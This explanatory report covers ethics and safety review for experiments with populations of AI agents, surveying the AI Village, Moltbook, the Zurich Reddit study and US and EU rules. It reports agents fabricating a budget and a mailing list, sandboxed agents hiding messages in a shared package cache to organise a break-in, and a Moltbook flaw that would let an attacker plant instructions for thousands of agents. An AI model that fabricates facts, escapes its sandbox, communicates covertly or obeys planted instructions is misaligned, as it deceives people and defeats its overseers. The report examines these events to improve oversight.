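# Ethics and safety review for open-ended experiments with populations of AI agents

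## What these experiments are and what a review is for

Since 2023, universities, companies, nonprofits and hobbyists have run experiments in which groups of AI agents share a simulated town, a forum or a chat room for days or months while people watch what happens. Some of these groups can also send email, open accounts and post on public websites. Before such an experiment starts, an ethics and safety review assesses who could be harmed, whether the benefit justifies the risk, and on what conditions the experiment may go ahead. Research ethics boards rarely review these experiments, because the boards exist to protect human subjects, which the agents are not. The people running an experiment usually make these decisions themselves.

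A small and fairly cheerful case shows the kind of experiment a reviewer would look at. On 15 May 2025 Adam Binksmith, co-founder of the charity AI Digest, confirmed a new goal to four AI agents. The full goal was the title of AI Digest's page about it, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Each agent had its own computer with internet access, and all four shared a group chat. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they sent eight emails to possible venues over the following weeks, and one agent negotiated with a venue until it turned out to cost $7,500. The agents had no money, but one of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, had made up a budget. The same agent later mentioned a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, and all four spent four days looking for it while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Staff eventually told the agents to forget about venues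 and pick a park. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 advertised the event on Twitter and found a volunteer host there, and on 18 June, 23 people gathered in San Francisco, listened to the story and voted on its plot.

The episode illustrates most of the terms a review needs. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools and memory that takes many steps towards a goal without approval of each one. A *population* is two or more agents that can affect one another in the same *run*, which is one continuous period of operation from launch to shutdown. The *operator*, here AI Digest, launches the run and can end it. The emails to venues were *outward actions*, meaning any messages, posts, edits, purchases or code changes that reach outside the operator's environment. The volunteer host was a *participant* because she knowingly agreed to take part. The venue staff who spent time on a customer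 with no money were *bystanders* because the run affected them and they had not agreed to take part.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. Ordinary software around the model does the rest. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the loop for the AI Village, the long-running project to which the park event belonged:

1. A server assembles a prompt. It holds the operator's description of the situation and the tools, the agent's memory file, and the latest events, including messages from other agents and the agent's own recent actions.
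2. The model returns text in a fixed format that picks one tool from a menu, such as a click at certain coordinates, a typed command or a message to the group chat.
3. The server carries out that action, takes a screenshot and builds the next prompt around it.
4. After every 40 actions the server prompts the model to write down what it will need later. The note goes onto the end of the memory file and a fresh session begins. When the file grows too long, the model rewrites it in shorter form.

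An agent's memory file gives it continuity from one day to the next, but the file is a lossy record. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that repeated summaries keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. A later session then starts from "resolved" or "verified" with no record of how weak the check was.

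The loop also needs a trigger. In the AI Village, a schedule starts the agents at a fixed hour each weekday, and any idle agent gets an automatic nudge. Agents can also have their own timers. Binksmith's launch post, *Introducing the AI Village*, mentions that GPT-4o kept using its pause tool, first for seconds, then a minute, then twelve hours, and that the staff did not know why.

A message from one agent enters another's prompt as text, alongside everything else the model has to go on. The phantom mailing list spread this way. One agent mentioned it, and a second created an empty file with its name, so there was then a file to look for. Agents can also influence one another without talking. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the state of its artificial society at time *t* as *x*(*t*) = (*s*₁(*t*), …, *s*ₙ(*t*), *z*(*t*)). Each *s* is the condition of one agent,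 such as its energy, money, job and memory, and *z* is what all the agents share, such as market prices. Each agent acts at its own decision times, and each action changes both that agent's *s* and the shared *z*. Other agents change *z* before the agent acts again, so a step that was possible when it was planned may fail. A reviewer who wants to know how agents could affect one another therefore has to look at the shared files, markets and caches as well as the chat.

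### Closed and open runs

In a *closed run*, the agents can act only inside an environment the operator owns, while in an *open run* they can write to or contact something outside it. A simulated economy is closed even if thousands of people log in to steer its inhabitants, because the agents still can't act outside the simulation. The AI Village is open because its agents have Gmail and GitHub accounts, which some have used to join Twitter, Substack and a merchandise service.

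Binksmith reports that after a period in which agents overestimated how welcome their messages would be, staff told them to request approval before contacting anyone who had not written first. Staff approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. This is only a partial safeguard because the rule is an instruction in a prompt, and an agent with a working mailbox is still in an open run. Until August 2025, any viewer could also write to the agents in the group chat, and viewers variously helped them when they were stuck, sent them on errands and trolled them.

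Operators can also be mistaken about which kind of run they have. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) recounts a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay inside sandboxes. The agents discovered that they could hide messages in a shared package cache, a store of downloaded software. They posted notes to one another there and organised a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer should therefore treat "closed" as a claim that needs testing.

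### From Smallville to the AI Village

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models, but they had to write the rules of behaviour by hand, usually to reproduce something familiar such as a market or a crowd. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, replaced these rules with a language model. Their cartoon town, Smallville, had 25 residents, each starting from a one-paragraph description. The software logged everything an agent experienced, retrieved entries by relevance, recency and importance, and had the model draw broader conclusions from them. The researchers gave one resident the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 17% to 74%.

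A year later the company Altera moved the idea into the video game Minecraft. In *Project Sid* (2024), villages of 30 agents sorted themselves into farmers, guards and blacksmiths. In another experiment, 25 taxpayers voted on amendments to their tax law, and after three anti-tax campaigners lobbied them, the average payment fell from 20% of an agent's goods to 9%. Twenty priests of a joke religion, Pastafarianism, were still winning converts after two hours. These results should be discounted somewhat, because the team supplied the tax law, the voting procedure, the campaigners and the priests, and counted any agent whose speech contained certain keywords as a convert. Altera ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but the game server became overloaded and agents stopped responding, so the analysis of religion rests on a single run of 500. In one preliminary test, Altera released 25 agents too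 far apart to meet. That test falls just outside the subject of this report, because agents that cannot interact are not a population.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology opened Aivilization to the public in 2025. The Decoder's *"Aivilization" experiment lets over 22,000 AI agents model what future societies could become* describes users who designed their own agents and could chat with them, nudge their careers or choose their housing. Fan and colleagues later found that prices in this society jumped and clustered as they do in real markets, and that wealth rose with education (a rank correlation of 0.648), though the designers had made education a condition of access to jobs. The running cost matters at least as much to a reviewer. The university put it at $2 per agent per month, while Smallville cost thousands of dollars for two simulated days, or roughly a hundred dollars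 or more per agent. Experiments on this scale used to need a grant, and a grant application is one of the few points at which somebody might ask about ethics.

Those three worlds were closed, whereas the AI Village has run on the open internet since it began in April 2025. It started with four agents running for about two hours a day, which AI Digest's timeline shows rising to three hours from July and four from October. Kozobarich reports that by 2026, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. Daily agent-hours had therefore risen from about 8 to 216. The AI Village newsletter gives the hours as nine to five Pacific time every weekday and mentions hopes of running around the clock. New models join as companies release them, old ones rarely leave, and their memories persist from one goal to the next. Binksmith told the Indian magazine Shaastra that people now hand whole tasks to agents,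 so somebody ought to study how agents behave over long periods. That is a good reason to run the project, but he also concedes that the staff do not examine or notice a great deal of what the agents produce.

The newest populations are larger, and some have many owners. Asaria and colleagues run Research City, which holds about ten thousand research agents. In a temporary community in California in June 2026, 239 residents each brought an agent for four weeks. According to Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026), the agents recommended 572 meetings between their owners, of which both sides accepted 147, and drafted a charter for themselves on a forum the residents had built. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories connected their agents to one preprint server and one chat workspace. Moltbook, a social network for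 agents, has a similar structure. Each owner in such an arrangement can switch off their own agents, but it is harder to say who can end the whole run. A reviewer should find that out before anything else.

### Why a protocol is not enough

In an open-ended run, the operator sets a broad goal or none, whereas most tests of AI systems set a task and score the result. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that predefined tasks cannot capture how societies change, and calls unpredictability "a feature to be embraced". *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-round "cocktail party" in which ten copies of one model had no assigned roles, relationships or objectives, and each agent chose whom to invite and when to leave. The agents increasingly went back to the same few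 partners, and the conversations of close pairs grew less like everyone else's. When the team repeated the party with another model, some sentences mixed English and Chinese.

Asaria and colleagues go further and hold that any large population of agents will acquire an organisation whether or not its designers provide one. They treat this as a premise and support it mainly with the OpenAI incident, where recruiters, veto rules and a division of labour appeared within days. One incident cannot establish a general law, but the premise still seems sound as a planning assumption, because an operator who prepares for organisation that never appears loses very little.

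Ordinary ethics review assumes a protocol that lists what the researchers will do, to whom, in what order and at what risk. If they want to do something else, they ask again. The protocol for the park event would have been eleven words long, and nobody could have predicted from it that a venue would end up negotiating over an imaginary budget. In September 2025 the Village's goal was to design and run an experiment on human subjects. According to the timeline's summary, which a model wrote and which may contain errors, the agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed and then discovered that they had never built in the conditions they meant to compare. A board would have caught that in a human researcher's protocol. Here the operator had no protocol to show at launch, because writing one was the agents' job.

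Even when nobody can list everything that could happen in an experiment, a reviewer can read in advance the parts of the setup that limit it: which tools and accounts the agents have, whom they can reach, what they can spend, and who is watching and when.

### What a review borrows, and what it decides

A review of these experiments can draw on three existing traditions. *Ethics boards*, called institutional review boards in the United States, are committees that approve research on people before it starts and protect people who did not design the study. Their present reach is narrow. For Smallville, the researchers' board approved the consent form for the 100 people who rated the agents' answers.

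*Simulation research* gives reviewers reason to suspect that the setup, rather than the agents, produced the behaviour. Huxiu cites an audit of 576 simulations in which the model could guess the study's purpose 65.2% of the time, and some group behaviours vanished or reversed on a rerun. *Red teaming* is authorised testing for ways a system can fail or be abused, and it adds the practice of attacking the setup before strangers do. All three are established practice in their own fields, but combining them for populations of agents is a proposal.

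A review has to decide whether a run may start and what will end it. The first decision always rests on incomplete knowledge, for the reasons above, so much of the protection has to come from the second. That protection is a *stopping rule*, a condition written before launch that obliges the operator to pause or end the run. Good intentions are a poor substitute for one. When the AI Village ran 20 hours a week, its staff typically sent one message to start a goal and between one and four to steer it, and when agents strayed far from the goal, the staff often left them alone to see how far they would go. This is a sensible way to learn about agents, but it gives the person who could stop a run a reason to keep watching when it starts to go wrong.

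## When existing rules require an ethics board

In the United States, part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46) sets out when research needs an ethics board. Researchers call its main part the Common Rule because many federal departments adopted the same text. The wording below comes from the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). An operator can work through four questions: is the run research, does it have a human subject, does an exemption cover it, and does the rule bind the institution at all?

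### The four questions in order

*Research* is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an investigation counts depends on its design, not the investigator's job title, so a public demonstration can include research. The definition excludes journalism that focuses on the specific people it collects information about. A hobbyist who releases ten agents into a forum for fun is probably not doing research, but one who logs everything, compares the models and publishes the comparison probably is. The AI Village is closer to the second case, because its staff run it to learn how agents behave.

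A *human subject* is a "living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living individual is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them. Interaction means "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject", and intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research. Private information covers behaviour in settings where people reasonably expect not to be recorded, and details they gave for a particular purpose and expect not to be made public.

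Two phrases in this definition are especially hard to apply to agents. Because of "about whom", a person who merely deals with an experiment is not a subject unless the researchers study that person, even if the experiment wastes a lot of their time. And because interaction means contact with an "investigator", an operator might argue that a message from an agent doesn't count. This argument seems weak, because the operator launched the agent and collects the replies, and few people would accept it for an automated survey. Sending messages to see how people react also looks like a manipulation of their environment.

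Some research with human subjects is *exempt*. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour qualify if the records do not identify anyone, or if disclosure would not expose people to legal, financial or reputational damage. If neither condition is met, they can still qualify after a limited board review. A separate exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, if the interventions are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass. If an intervention involves deception, subjects must agree beforehand to being unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes. Another exemption covers the reuse of identifiable information that is already public. At most universities the board's office, rather than the researcher, decides whether an exemption applies.

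Prior agreement from participants can permit considerable deception. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy. The users had consented at the start, after learning that they might encounter persuasive information, and the human research offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The team also built a system that instantly alerted staff to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could respond.

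The rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company or charity that funds its own research. Many universities choose to apply the rule to all their research, and state law can cover more research than the federal rule, as Maryland's does.

Facebook's emotional contagion study shows how large the gap in ethics review can be. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes how the company altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to change how they felt, and published the results in 2014. A Cornell professor co-wrote the paper, but Cornell's board decided the project did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment. Most operators of large agent populations are also companies or charities.

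HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research and make minor protocol changes easier. APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary*.

### When a board may waive consent

If a study needs a board, its subjects normally have to give informed consent. The board can waive this, but only if it finds and documents that the study meets every one of these conditions:

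1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the work with information that identifies nobody.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
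5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

The word "practicably" is easy to interpret too broadly. Telling people which comments a machine wrote may ruin a study of whether they can tell. But if researchers don't ask a forum for consent because they expect its members to refuse, the study's method isn't the obstacle. Consent means nothing unless people are free to refuse, so a board should not accept an expected refusal as a reason for not asking.

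Even in a full review, the criteria for approval concern risks to subjects, and boards are told to disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The criteria therefore give little weight to harm to bystanders who are not subjects, or to harm that strangers later cause with the published code.

The rule on changes is also awkward for open-ended runs. Researchers must get the board's approval before making a change, except to remove an immediate hazard. Agents may change the plan several times a day, so a board would have to approve limits on the run rather than a list of steps.

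### Four kinds of run under the American test

The first example is a closed town. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss how to divide a budget, such as a $10 million community grant, for 30 rounds. They then gave the copies a short personality questionnaire to see whether talking had changed their answers. This is clearly research, but it involves no living individuals, so the test ends at the second question.

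The paper includes the standard checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The team answered "not applicable" to the item on ethics board approval because the experiments involved "synthetic LLM agents and no human subjects". This is the usual answer, and it is right for this study. It would be wrong for a closed town if the researchers also studied the people who steered the agents, or built the agents from identifiable private records. The Smallville researchers needed consent from the people who rated their agents' answers, even though the town had no human residents.

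"Not applicable" is a riskier answer in an open run, because researchers who see the agents as their subject may forget that people wrote half of the correspondence. Even when the answer is correct, a reader can learn very little from it, since the item concerns risks to study participants. A separate item covers broader impacts, but its guidance is mostly about how people might use a finished technology rather than the experiment's effects on strangers while it was running.

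Agents that email strangers are harder to classify. During the AI Village's park event, staff were studying the agents, so the venue employees who answered them were probably not human subjects. They would have been if the operator had collected their replies to learn which style of message people answered most often, because an investigator would then have obtained information about living individuals by communicating with them. An unsolicited message with a made-up budget isn't a survey, and the recipients have not agreed to be deceived, so neither of those exemptions would apply. An institution bound by the rule would need board approval and a waiver of consent. Economists have run similar studies for decades by sending fictitious job applications to employers, commonly with a board's approval and without the employers' consent.

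The definition also applies when the operator leaves the design to the agents. When the Village's agents recruited people for their own experiment in September 2025, those people were answering questions for a study, regardless of who wrote it. Meeting the definition doesn't by itself make the Common Rule binding, and the rule would not bind a charity without federal support.

The need for review is much clearer when agents post in a forum whose users don't know about the experiment. If the researchers record how those users respond, the users are human subjects. If the agents pass as human, the study can't use the exemption for benign interventions unless the users agreed beforehand. An institution bound by the rules needs an ethics board to review the study, and the board must be able to justify waiving informed consent.

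The remaining case is collecting posts written by agents whose owners are people. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from Moltbook, the social network for agents. The public dataset they used also held comments, usernames and agent profiles, and they did not need to contact anyone. An agent's posts about consciousness are not information about a living individual, and reusing material that is already public is usually exempt. Most such studies would therefore not need full review in the United States.

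An owner can tell an assistant about an illness or a quarrel at work, and the assistant can then mention it in a post that the owner never chose to publish. The owner gave that detail for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay private, which matches the regulation's description of private information. The exemption probably still applies because the post is public by the time a researcher downloads it, but a careful researcher would search for such details and remove them before analysing or sharing the data.

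Researchers who study human posts have been casual about ethics review for years. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. It also describes a paper that its researchers retracted after the community they had studied complained of distress, even though they had obtained ethical approval. Approval is therefore weak evidence that the people studied will find the research acceptable.

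### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. For about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments there without revealing that AI had written them. The Decoder reports that they posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Some of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

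The researchers also used a second model to guess each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that they could tailor the arguments to that person. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

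An ethics committee had reviewed the chatbot study as one of four in a project on reducing polarisation in political discourse, according to a university spokeswoman quoted in The Washington Post (2025). The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its assessments were recommendations with no legal force, the university told 404 Media, and responsibility lay with the researchers.

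The committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again, according to the forum moderators' notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They had also relied on a provision for group applications that doesn't require the details of each study to be settled. This case is a good argument against using such a provision without firm limits, though its appeal for an open-ended run is clear.

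The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint, asked the university to prevent publication, and informed the forum's users in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. It also quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell was more worried about the forum, which depends on people believing that they are arguing with other people.

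The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter review and prior coordination with online communities. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers later decided not to publish. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) nevertheless examines the persuasive tactics of the covert comments. Reddit announced formal legal demands and banned the accounts. Alpert and Adams note that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, leaving the moderators to deal with the other 13.

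American law did not apply in Zurich, but its waiver conditions are still useful for judging the case. Whether the risk was minimal is debatable, since a rape survivor may read a fabricated account of rape. The claim that asking for consent was impracticable is weaker. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, and later teams have obtained consent before deceiving people about their conversation partners. The strongest reply is that volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people on a real forum. This gives field evidence some extra value, but hardly enough to excuse profiling people in secret.

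The Zurich accounts were less autonomous than agents in an open-ended run because a person reviewed each comment. Agents that post without approval could deceive people in the same way, but without the one safeguard the researchers had.

### The University of Minnesota and Linux

An older dispute shows how a board can review an experiment and find that it involves no human subjects. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software by offering small, plausible repairs. They emailed patches under invented names to maintainers of Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* described three such patches. The researchers said they warned the maintainers before anyone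 could merge the bad code.

The researchers had not asked an ethics board beforehand because they thought they were studying the patch review process, not the reviewers. After critics objected, the university's board determined that the work was not human research. In April 2021 another batch of faulty patches arrived from the same research group, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. That May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported on a review of 435 past contributions from the university. Most were sound, but developers had to spend time checking them all.

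The board's decision depends on how "about whom" is read. On a narrow reading, the information was about a procedure for approving patches. Arguably, a better reading is that the researchers communicated with identifiable people, deceived them, and recorded whether they noticed. The greatest burden fell on developers who had never corresponded with the researchers and would not have been subjects under any reading.

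The moderators in the Zurich case made a similar point: "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." The Common Rule defines human subjects as individuals, so it doesn't easily cover lost trust on a forum or wasted time on a software project. Agents with email and GitHub accounts can cause both kinds of harm even if nobody planned to study a community.

### The Menlo Report's wider test

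Computer security researchers already have guidance for this problem in the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts research ethics to work on computers and networks, and has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. In practice, it differs from the Common Rule because researchers must also consider people who are affected by the work but are not its subjects. A reviewer first lists everyone the experiment could affect, then works out how it could help or harm them, and only then considers whether it should go ahead.

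The venue employees who negotiated with an agent that had no money count under this test, as do the Linux developers who re-examined 435 contributions. The Menlo Report has no legal force, but conferences can give it some weight through their own rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences and finds that all six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, while four refer to the Menlo Report directly or indirectly. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must analyse the stakeholders, weigh the harms, list their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated, and explain their decision to proceed.

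Happe and Cito then audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced agents for offensive security work. They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the conference rules:

| What the papers reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| Some statement about ethics | 68% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the system | 57% |
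| Both positive and negative consequences | 44% |
| A separate ethics section | 37% |
| A concrete mitigation of misuse | 15% |

The pattern is consistent with researchers thinking of safety mainly as protecting their own laboratory. Isolating an agent from the rest of the network protects the current experiment, but it doesn't protect people who encounter a copy of the agent after its release. Fewer than one paper in twenty acknowledged that better models would make the same system more dangerous.

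The auditors judged that ethics review was not relevant to 44 of the papers. Nine others might have benefited from a review but disclosed none, and the remaining paper mentioned a screening that had concluded no board was necessary. Four of the nine involved contact only with dedicated test systems over the public internet. The auditors included them because an accident on that route could affect unrelated people. That is a sensible reason, but such a risk is not part of the Common Rule's definition of a subject.

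The audit measures only what papers report, so a team may have consulted a board or taken precautions without mentioning it. Most of the papers also predate the new conference rules. One author did the initial coding, both authors discussed difficult cases, and two language models served as a check. The agents in the audit are security tools, not social populations. The figures are still fairly good evidence that researchers describe a danger to outsiders much more readily than they act to reduce it. A reviewer should ask for the mitigation itself and not accept a paragraph acknowledging the risk.

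### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a product law, does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but this second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not cover a company that tests an unreleased population of agents inside its own simulation. If the company lets the same agents interact with the public, it can no longer rely on the pre-market exclusion.

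A run that falls outside the exclusion does not automatically come under the Act's testing rules. Article 60 concerns high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and attempts to influence how people vote. Agents that organise a picnic are not high-risk in this sense, but agents that a company is testing to screen job applicants could well be, and so could a persuasion system intended to sway an election.

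For systems it does cover, Article 60 requires the provider to submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, obtain its approval, and register the test. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and take immediate measures to limit the damage or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

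Article 61 requires people to give informed consent before they take part in a test. They must first receive clear information about the test's purpose, its duration and any inconvenience, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for the AI system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. The provider must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement, but research is not exempt on the grounds that asking for consent might affect the result.

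Reversibility would be a hard condition for many open runs to meet. An operator can cancel an agent's rejection of a job application, but cannot take back an email that a thousand people have read. To meet the condition, an operator would have to hold back most outward actions until a person had checked them.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay may not also cover Articles 60 and 61, which are in a separate chapter on innovation with an original date of 2 August 2026.

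Article 60 does not replace an ethics board. It leaves in place any ethical review that EU or national law requires, and the market surveillance authority supervises a product test, which does not involve judging whether an experiment on people is worth doing.

### University review in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for most social research. The law requires ethical review for some work, such as clinical trials of medicines and intrusive research on people who lack the capacity to consent. For nearly all other research, the requirement comes from university policy and grant conditions. Committees generally review research that involves human participants or their personal data, and give low-risk projects a shorter review. The American argument about whether a study is technically exempt therefore matters less to British researchers, but a private operator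 with no university or grant is as free to proceed without a committee as in the United States.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is a fairly ordinary example of the ethics review system working. Participants gave informed consent and held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's departmental ethics committee approved the research, as did the Research Assurance Board at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own internal reviewers.

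## Who can review an experiment that no board has to see

A hobbyist, a startup and a government evaluator can all launch an open run without asking anyone outside. Most such runs involve no one who meets the legal definition of a human subject. Some organisations, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have internal reviewers, but those reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the run to happen. A funder, a model provider or the company that hosts the server may still be able to refuse. Moltbook, the social network for agents, is a good test of whether any of them would do so in time.

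### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, started building Moltbook in the last week of January 2026. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes how he bought a Mac mini, installed the open-source agent software OpenClaw, named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, and told it he wanted a version of Reddit where only agents could post directly. He said publicly that he had written none of the code. Five days after he began, the site claimed 1.5 million agents.

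Owners joined Moltbook by giving their agent a text file with instructions to add the site to its recurring tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it. Owners ran the agents on their own machines, often with access to their files and accounts. Moltbook was therefore an open run in which part of every agent's instructions came from a single website.

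The figure of 1.5 million counts registrations, and anyone could register agents in a loop. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted only agents that had created a post or a community. It found 217 early on 30 January, 3,627 by the end of that day and 12,684 a day later, which is less than 1% of the advertised population. The site kept growing, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later counted about 185,000 active agents. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registrations.

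It is harder to tell how much the owners steered their agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate this. An unattended agent wakes on a schedule, so the gaps between its posts should be similar, while a person prompting it at irregular times makes them vary. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their mean. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% had a ratio below 0.5, which suggests a schedule, and 36.8% had a ratio above 1, which suggests human prompting. Four accounts, apparently under one controller, wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account, though two of the six originators had posted too little to classify.

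The timing measure is rough. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours at the start of February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes. Either could make an unattended agent look irregular. People clearly steered much of what happened on Moltbook, but the exact share is uncertain.

The outage followed a security failure. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in code that the site sent to every browser. Such a key is safe if the database has proper access rules, but Moltbook's had none. The researchers could read login tokens for all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. They could also rewrite any post. Thousands of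 agents took those posts as input, so an attacker could have planted instructions for all of them. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and his team fixed the flaws in stages over about three hours.

A competent outsider would probably have found this fault in an afternoon, but nobody was required to ask for a review before launch. Model providers could have cut off customers who connected agents to the site, but each provider saw only its own share of the traffic. The database host could have closed the account, and X could have blocked the posts that owners used to verify their agents. None of these companies had much reason to look until something went wrong.

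Schlicht had the most control, and more than one would expect from the number of owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the site. After Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Another change seems to have backfired, as the share of posts flagged as spam nearly doubled when Moltbook introduced a puzzle to verify posts while loosening its rules on following other agents.

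These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, and the March result covers only four days after the change. They are still good evidence that one person could slow a population of agents with thousands of owners by editing a file. In a run like this, a reviewer should find out whether such a file exists and who can edit it. Shutting down the website would be only a partial remedy, because the agents would still be running on their owners' machines.

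Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Meta changed the site's terms within days. The old terms described agents as responsible for what they posted and expected owners to monitor them. The new terms, quoted in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, make each owner "solely responsible for your AI agents". Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* reports a message in which a Meta executive praised the site's registry, where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

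Knowing who owns each agent would have helped in January. But the new clause only assigns blame after harm has happened, and assigns it to owners rather than to the company that writes the shared checklist.

### Reviewers who can act before launch

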